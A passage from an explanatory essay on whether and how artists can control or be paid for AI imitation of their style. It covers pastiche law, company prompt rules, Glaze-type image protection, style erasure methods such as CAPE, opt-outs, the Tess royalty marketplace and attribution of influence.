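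The EU's pastiche exception matters when an imitation does contain such elements. Member states must allow some use of protected work for caricature, parody or pastiche. Advocate General Nicholas Emiliou, an adviser to the Court of Justice, proposed a definition of pastiche in a non-binding opinion of June 2025, in a case about a two-second music sample. He defined it as an artistic creation that evokes an existing work by adopting its "aesthetic language", is noticeably different from it, and is meant to be recognised as an imitation.

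On this definition, a family photo in the style of Studio Ghibli might well qualify, even if it included a cat that looked too much like one from the films. A company that secretly used a generator to imitate a freelancer's style and avoid paying her would have more trouble, because it wouldn't want anyone to recognise the imitation. It is also debatable whether a picture made with a one-line prompt is an artistic creation. Britain has a similar exception, but in 2022 a judge refused to apply it to a dinner show that reused the characters of the sitcom *Only Fools and Horses*, because putting those characters in a new scene was not the same as imitating a style.

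Japan allows people to copy works for purposes such as data analysis, as long as they don't aim to enjoy the expression in them and don't unreasonably harm the owner's interests. In its 2024 guidance on AI, Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs treated an artist's style as an idea and said that competition from large numbers of pictures in the same style is not in itself unreasonable harm. A few members of the committee that drafted the guidance disagreed. The Agency thus rejected a theory very similar to market dilution, which the US Copyright Office endorsed a year later.

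The guidance is stricter about fine-tuning. The exception may not apply if a developer trains a model on a small set of one creator's works to produce pictures that share those works' creative expression. This distinguishes Kalu's model of Hollie Mengert's work from a general generator, which neither fair use nor the European exceptions explicitly do. But a developer can still argue that the aim was only to reproduce the style, and a court would then have to separate style from expression, which American judges find difficult.

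### Should there be a right in style?

Yi thinks the old rule suits a world in which imitating an artist took skill and time. As a model for a new one, Yi suggests US law on architecture, which protects a building's overall form and arrangement but not standard features such as arches. A similar law could protect Van Gogh's combination of swirling strokes and strong colours without protecting either one on its own.

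The analogy with architecture supports less than Yi wants. An architect's copyright covers the design of a particular building, and doesn't stop anyone from designing a different one that looks like her work. A painter already has roughly the same protection for each painting. The new right would have to cover pictures the painter never made, but the rule that copyright doesn't protect ideas is meant to leave others free to make those pictures.

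A legal right to one's style would be hard to limit to machines. Many illustrators draw like their teachers or favourite artists. If the right applied to everyone, a young illustrator could receive a legal threat for drawing too much like someone better known, and might give in because she couldn't afford a trial. A right against AI imitation alone would spare people who work entirely by hand, but many artists use AI for sketches or backgrounds. Even an illustrator who fine-tuned a model on her own pictures could infringe the rights of somebody with a similar style.

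She could not easily predict the outcome either. Even the art experts in Deliège's study seldom agreed on how close an imitation was. Judges and juries, who have less training, would have to decide similar questions and also determine who had the style first. Software that identifies the features two artists share might help them, though it makes many mistakes.

Large owners would probably gain the most from a right in style. The Department of Justice makes a related objection to compulsory licences for training. It argues that the fees would go mainly to old media companies, because they own the most text, and that only the largest technology companies could afford them. Such a right might concentrate ownership further. Clients such as Disney own some of the pictures in which Mengert developed her style, and could claim a share of that style. A studio that owned its house style could also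 sue a former animator for continuing to draw the way she had for twenty years.

A legislature could answer this last objection by giving the right only to individual artists and forbidding them to sell it. That would leave out Studio Ghibli and the hundreds of animators who helped make its style.

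## What could give artists control over their style, or payment for it?

Artists have no general legal right in their style, and a new right would be hard to limit, so the available remedies mostly depend on companies' rules, software or contracts. Some would let artists prevent imitation and others would get them paid for it, but an artist who wants one may not want the other.

### Company rules on artists' names

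A company that runs a generator can refuse prompts that name an artist. OpenAI was doing this by 2023, when its published safety notes for the DALL-E 3 generator described refusing requests for living artists' styles, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Halts Studio Ghibli-Style Images Trend*. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) says that OpenAI's earlier models also refused studios' styles. In March 2025 OpenAI kept the refusal for individual living artists but told O'Brien and Parvini that it "permits broader studio styles". The rule worked inconsistently at first. In The Decoder's tests, reported in *OpenAI blocks artist names in image prompts but allows studio styles*, some requests for Ghibli pictures produced copyright warnings and others produced the pictures.

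By late 2026, the main companies' published rules had little to say about artists.

| Rules | Date | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, usage policies | In force from 20 November 2026 | No mention of artists' names or styles; a ban on attempts to infringe intellectual property |
| Midjourney, terms of service | In force from 27 May 2026 | No mention of artists' names or styles; a similar ban, and a procedure for copyright and trademark complaints |
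| Adobe Stock, content policy | Updated 2 September 2026 | Sellers of AI pictures may not use artists' names, or phrases such as "in the style of", in prompts, titles or keywords |

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) reports safety tests of the image generator the company released in September. The tests cover sexual content, hate, violence, political content and several other categories, but the card does not mention artists' styles. The *System Card* (2026) for the previous version does not mention them either. OpenAI may still refuse prompts that name some artists without announcing it, but artists have no published promise that it will.

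An illustrator who objects to companies using her pictures to build a competing product is asking for much the same protection that OpenAI and Midjourney claim for their own products. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) forbid customers to train rival models on its output, and Midjourney's *Terms of Service* (2026) forbid customers to use the service to develop competing products. The cases differ in that customers agree to these terms, whereas artists who posted pictures online had no contract with the companies that collected the pictures. OpenAI also gives a safety reason for its rule, which is that a rival model could gain its models' abilities without their safeguards.

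Adobe's *Content policy for artist names, known people, fictional characters* (2026) is the strictest of the three, and makes no exception for studios or dead artists. In 2024 the trust that manages the photographer Ansel Adams's legacy complained about AI pictures in his style on Adobe Stock. PetaPixel's *Adobe Stock Getting New Tools to Protect Real Artists From AI-Generated Harm* (2024) found soon afterwards that a search for "photo in the style of ansel adams" returned nothing. But the rule deals mainly with words, so a seller can label the same picture "black-and-white mountains", and Adobe has no easy way to know what prompt produced it. The rule prevents sellers from using an artist's name to sell imitations, which was Hollie Mengert's main complaint, but it can leave the imitation on sale with no credit to anyone.

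Prompt filters have a similar weakness, because they miss users who describe a style without naming the artist or who attach a picture as an example. The company also has to know an artist's name to filter it, so filters are more likely to protect Greg Rutkowski than an illustrator with a few hundred followers.

### Can the line between artist and studio be defended?

OpenAI's distinction has some basis in the identity argument. Hundreds of people have drawn in Ghibli's house style, so a new picture in that style is less likely to look like one person's statement than a new comic in Sarah Andersen's style is.

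Ghibli, however, is a poor example of the difference between a studio's style and a living artist's. Many viewers think of the style as Hayao Miyazaki's, and he was alive, aged 84, when OpenAI allowed it. Users could get much the same picture by typing his studio's name instead of his own. The labour argument doesn't support the distinction, since living animators drew many of the films. The distinction also doesn't help a freelancer who works under a studio name.

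A better rule would depend on whether viewers will mistake a picture for the work of a particular living person, and on what the picture is for. It would probably allow the portrait of Mali the cat but not an advertisement in the style of an illustrator who had turned the job down. It would be harder to enforce than a list of names, because a company usually can't tell what a customer will do with a picture.

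In practice, owners with valuable characters and good lawyers get the most control. Disney sent Google a cease-and-desist letter in December 2025, and Android Authority's *Good luck using Nano Banana to fake your Disney vacation* reports that Google's generator later blocked requests for Disney characters. Disney had meanwhile licensed its characters to OpenAI for use in ChatGPT and the video app Sora, which closed in April 2026, according to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026). Disney could threaten to sue over its characters, but an illustrator whose only complaint is about style usually can't make that threat.

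### Altering a picture before publishing it

Artists can also try to make their pictures harder for AI models to learn from. Glaze, the best-known tool for this, slightly changes a picture's pixels before the artist posts it. It chooses a style very different from the artist's own, then makes small changes that shift a neural network's representation of the picture toward that style. A charcoal portrait may still look like charcoal to a person while a model learns something closer to abstract painting. Someone who fine-tunes a generator on such pictures should then get the wrong style. Glaze's developers reported in 2023 that it disrupted imitation more than 92% of the time under normal conditions.

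StyleProtect, by Tang and colleagues, interferes with fine-tuning more directly. The program repeatedly trains the four cross-attention layers that respond most to style and little to content, and adjusts the picture to make that training fail. Tang and colleagues tested it on three to five pictures by each of 30 artists. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on protected and unprotected pictures and used CSD, the style-scoring model described earlier, to compare the results with the originals.

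| Protection | Similarity to the artist's style (lower is better) | Visible change to the picture (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28 | 0 |
| Glaze | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| Mist, another tool | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| StyleProtect | 0.23 | 0.26 |

These results are less encouraging than they look. CSD's developers suggested that a score below 0.5 means the style is absent, and imitations made from the unprotected pictures scored only 0.28, so by that standard there was little imitation to prevent. A second measure of style was almost the same without protection (32.83) as with StyleProtect (32.97). Glaze did worse than no protection in this test.

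StyleProtect did better on five cartoon styles, where similarity fell from 0.44 to 0.25. That test is closer to a working illustrator's situation than a test on Monet, because Stable Diffusion had already been trained on many of his paintings. But when Tang and colleagues halved the permitted change to the pixels, the similarity score for the 30 artists rose to 0.32, so an artist who wants her portfolio to look untouched may get no benefit.

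Independent tests have found that this kind of protection can fail, and an artist who trusts it may post work she would otherwise have kept offline. It also can't help with pictures that companies have already collected, or with unprotected copies on clients' websites. Tang and colleagues tested only Stable Diffusion 1.5, a model from 2022, and say they still need to try other designs. For now, these tools may be worth using against a hobbyist with an old model, but an artist shouldn't rely on them when deciding what to publish.

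### Removing a style from a model

A company whose generator has already learned a style can try to erase it. One well-known method, ESD, reverses guidance by training the network to move away from the prompt. In the earlier example, the network predicted 0.5 with the prompt and 0.2 without it, a difference of 0.3. If the prompt is an artist's name, ESD might train the network to predict 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 instead of 0.5, so that the name steers pictures away from the style.

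Erasing a style from a model is difficult because the same parts of the network help to produce other pictures. In *From Concept Erasure to Style Purification*, Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026) measured how the effect of erasing a concept is spread across a model's layers. They took models from which a concept had been erased and copied the 16 altered cross-attention layers into the original model one at a time. For artists' styles, the most important layer accounted for 21% of the sum of the layers' separate effects, compared with 26% for objects and 72% for celebrities' faces. Styles were therefore much more spread out across the layers than faces, but only slightly more than objects.

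For each concept erased, Zhang and colleagues also measured the damage to 24 others, eight closely related to it, eight moderately related and eight distantly related. If the damage were even, each group would account for a third of it. For styles, the closely related group accounted for 34.5% of the damage and the distant group for 32.5%. For objects, the shares were 39.4% and 29.4%. A developer who erases Monet's style and then checks only that the model can still imitate Renoir and Sisley could therefore miss much of the damage. These shares don't show how severe the damage was.

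Their own method, CAPE, leaves the model's weights alone and acts only when someone requests a protected style. Suppose the prompt is "a dog in the style of Van Gogh". CAPE compares what happens inside the network for three prompts:

- the requested one;
- one with the same style but different content, such as a Van Gogh house;
- one with the same content but a different style, such as a Monet dog.

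It then looks for patterns of activity that the first two share but the first and third don't. In simplified form, each pattern gets the score

S / (V + 0.2 × C)

where S is how strongly the pattern links the two Van Goghs, C is how strongly it links the two dogs, and V is how much it varies within the requested picture. If thick swirls have S = 8, C = 1 and V = 2, they score 8 / 2.2, or about 3.6. A dog's outline with S = 2, C = 9 and V = 2 scores only about 0.5. CAPE keeps the 15 highest-scoring patterns and subtracts them from part of the network's self-attention, the mechanism that relates distant parts of a picture. It subtracts more where the style is strong, as in a swirling sky, and less elsewhere. The multiplier runs from 0.6 to 1.8, so a style response of 5 becomes 2 at the weakest setting and −4 at the strongest.

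Zhang and colleagues compared CAPE with seven other methods on seven artists' styles, using three prompts and five random starting points for each. The table shows CAPE and its two closest rivals.

| Method | Change in texture (Gram matrices) | Change in overall style (CSD) | Fall in match with the artist's name | Requested objects still recognisable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPE | 0.149 | 0.248 | 3.01 | 97.5% |
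| MACE | 0.108 | 0.274 | 4.88 | 97.3% |
| ESD-x, a version of ESD | 0.097 | 0.366 | 4.30 | 93.4% |

ESD-x shows the trade-off most clearly, since it changed the overall style most but lost more of the requested objects. CAPE removed the most texture and kept the most objects. But MACE, which unlike CAPE alters the model, kept almost as many objects and did better on the other two measures of style. With about 100 pictures per method, a difference of 0.2 percentage points in recognisable objects means very little. CAPE's main advantage is that it shouldn't affect prompts unrelated to a protected artist, but this table doesn't measure that.

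Erasure could help artists whose styles a large company agrees to protect. It does little against someone who runs an openly released model at home, because they can leave CAPE out or fine-tune an erased model again. It is also unclear what complete removal would mean. If Malevé is right that a generator can imitate Karla Ortiz partly because it learned from artists who paint somewhat like her, a company might have to damage the generator's ability to imitate their styles in order to remove hers.

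### Opting out, and training on licensed pictures

Leaving an artist's pictures out of the training data from the start would be simpler. Under an opt-out system, a company uses everything except what people ask it to exclude. In late 2022, Stability AI agreed to honour opt-out requests for its next major model, Stable Diffusion 3. Artists could make these requests through a website run by the start-up Spawning, which said the following spring that they covered more than 80 million pictures.

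Opt-outs put the work on the artist, who has to know about the system and find copies of her pictures on other people's websites. Removing only some of them may achieve nothing. An illustrator with 900 pictures in the data who got two thirds of them removed would still have 300, which is roughly the number at which older versions of Stable Diffusion began to imitate artists by name. She also cannot withdraw pictures from a model that a company has already released.

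A company can instead block particular outputs, as OpenAI did with Sora by letting rights holders opt their characters out. eWeek's *OpenAI's Sora 2 Will Not Recreate Your Copyrighted Character* suggests that blocking may have been easier than removing works from the training data. Blocking works better for a company with a list of characters than for an artist with a recognisable way of drawing.

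Licensing training data reverses the default by requiring a company to get permission first. Adobe built its Firefly generator largely on pictures from Adobe Stock. It says it does not train Firefly on customers' content and forbids others to train on work that artists post on Behance, its portfolio site. But Creative Bloq's *Artists are collaborating with a new 'ethical' AI image generator* notes that some stock contributors complained they couldn't opt out, and that Adobe Stock contains AI-generated pictures, including some made with Midjourney. A contributor can sell Adobe a Midjourney picture in good faith without either of them having asked the artists whose work Midjourney was trained on.

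Licensing the training data answers the charge that a company took artists' labour, at least where the artists really agreed, but it doesn't stop imitation. A customer can still upload an unlicensed artist's work as an example. The Letter Two's *Adobe Firefly Unlocks Custom Models for Public Beta* (2026) describes a feature that lets users train a model on 10 to 30 pictures if they affirm that they have the necessary rights. This is useful to an illustrator who wants help with repetitive work in her own style, but a stranger could easily claim those rights falsely and train a model on her portfolio.

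### What happened when artists licensed their own styles

The best-documented attempt to pay artists for their styles was a marketplace called Tess, which Kapwing, a video-software company, opened in May 2024 and closed in January 2026. Each artist supplied 10 to 20 works, according to PR Newswire's *Tess is the first AI image generator that pays artists*, and Kapwing fine-tuned a version of Stable Diffusion on those works. Subscribers could generate pictures with that artist's model. The artists got half of the subscription revenue, shared according to how often customers used each model.

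Kapwing's *Learnings from Paying Artists Royalties for AI-Generated Art* reports that 6.5% of the 325 artists Kapwing approached joined Tess. All 11 of the illustration agencies it contacted said no. About 37 artists eventually took part, including some who applied on their own. Kapwing offered the 25 founding artists advances of $300 to $4,000 and paid out $18,000 in total. Tess earned only $12,172 from 142 customers in 20 months, and no artist earned more than their advance.

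Without the advances, the artists' half of the revenue would have been about $6,086, or about $8 a month each if shared equally among 37 people over 20 months.

Kapwing blames Tess's failure on the timing, its own divided attention and the unsettled law. It had argued that because each picture came out in one artist's style, the artist would own the copyright and could license the picture to the customer. A large US media company considered using Tess instead of banning AI pictures, but its lawyers refused while the main copyright cases were undecided. Tess also had to compete with generators such as Midjourney, and marketplaces like it will struggle as long as customers can use those generators to imitate artists without asking or paying them.

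Emory Business' *AI Art* reports experiments in which people valued an AI picture more when they knew the artist would be paid, and preferred payment for each use to a flat fee for training. Tess offered almost exactly this arrangement and found few buyers. Such experiments probably overstate what people will spend, though Tess had too little publicity to be a good test of demand.

Many of the artists who refused did so for reasons other than money. One worried about what others might express in her style, telling Kapwing, "I don't want it used by a cigarette brand". Others objected to AI art on principle or feared that colleagues would turn on them. Some of those who joined hoped to use AI for dull commissions, such as gift tags and wine labels, and spend the time on better ones. Kapwing now offers artists private models of their own styles, so they can get this help without putting their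 styles on a marketplace.

### Measuring influence

Each Tess model imitated one artist, so Kapwing could pay that artist whenever a customer used the model. But Stable Diffusion, the underlying model, had already been trained on billions of other pictures, whose makers got nothing from Tess. To pay them too, Kapwing would have needed to know how much each had contributed, as any larger scheme would.

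An equal payment for every training picture would be easy to calculate but nearly worthless to artists. If a company trained on 5 billion pictures and set aside $10 million a year, each picture would earn a fifth of a cent, and an illustrator with 300 pictures would get 60 cents a year. She would earn the same as someone with 300 eBay listing photographs in the training data, even if thousands of customers wanted her style. To pay artists for their style, the company would have to estimate whose work affected which generated images.

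Companies could use several rough measures:

- **Names in prompts.** The company pays an artist whenever a user types the artist's name. This is cheap to count, but it misses users who describe the style or upload an example. Early Stable Diffusion users concentrated on a few dozen famous names, so most artists would get little.
- **Similarity.** Software compares each new picture with artists' work and pays whoever is closest. But similarity isn't influence. A picture might look like a Sisley because the model learned from Monet, or resemble an artist whose work was never in the training data.
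- **Sales.** Adobe based its 2023 bonus for stock contributors on how many pictures they had supplied for Firefly and how often customers had licensed them. This rewards popular stock pictures, whether or not they affect what Firefly produces.

A more exact measure of an artist's influence is the difference between what the model produces now and what it would have produced without her pictures. The direct way to measure this is to retrain the model without them. Verma and colleagues put the cost of a much smaller set of experiments at around $10 million, so nobody will do this for every artist. Researchers have cheaper methods that estimate the effect from the finished model, but they still have to retrain some models to check the estimates.

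Even perfect measurements would not settle who should be paid what. Suppose two illustrators draw almost identically, and a style that earns $100 could be learned from either one's pictures alone. Removing either illustrator changes nothing because the other remains, so each seems to deserve nothing, even though the $100 depends entirely on their work. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, deals with this by averaging what each person adds over every order in which they could join. Whoever joins first adds $100 and the other adds nothing, so each gets $50. With 20 artists, there are more than a million possible groups to consider, so a real scheme would need to approximate this calculation too.

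Some companies already offer payments of this kind. Bria, which trains generators on licensed pictures, says it pays the pictures' owners according to how much their work influenced each generated image. Artists can't easily check these payments. Current methods may be good enough to divide money among broad groups, or to show that a model fine-tuned on one artist's work relies heavily on it, but they can't reliably calculate the exact amount an illustrator is owed for a single image. Leitch and Chen want software to record where styles come from, which could help artists get credit even when nobody can calculate a fair price.

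### Does licensing cure commodification or complete it?

Some people would object to Tess even if it had paid its artists well. A licensing scheme puts a price on a style and excludes people who don't pay, which Ogbogu Kalu's free model of Mengert's work did not do. On this view, royalties complete the commodification of style and encourage artists to think of their own style as an asset that earns passive income.

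This description is accurate, but whether it is also a criticism depends on what was wrong with commodification. If the problem was that a stranger took the style without asking or paying, a freely agreed licence solves it, and there is nothing shameful in an illustrator earning money from wine labels she would rather not draw. If the problem is that style loses its meaning when nobody is using it to work anything out, payment makes no difference. Leitch and Chen's argument about endless supply also applies to licensed models, which can flood the market as easily as unlicensed ones, so the artist may find that each use of her style is worth less every year.

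An artist can protect herself by limiting how a model of her style is used. She could license it for one campaign, approve each use, forbid political advertising, and withdraw it if her style changes. But every condition makes the product less convenient and more like an ordinary commission. A customer who wants an instant picture will probably use a generator that doesn't require her permission.

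Consent also means less when the artist can't afford to refuse. Clients have already pushed illustrators towards work-for-hire contracts, and they could add the right to train a model to those contracts. An illustrator who needed the job might agree, and lose many future commissions in exchange for one fee. Illustrators would have a better chance of refusing such terms if they bargained together, through a union or a collecting society, because a client couldn't then simply hire another illustrator.
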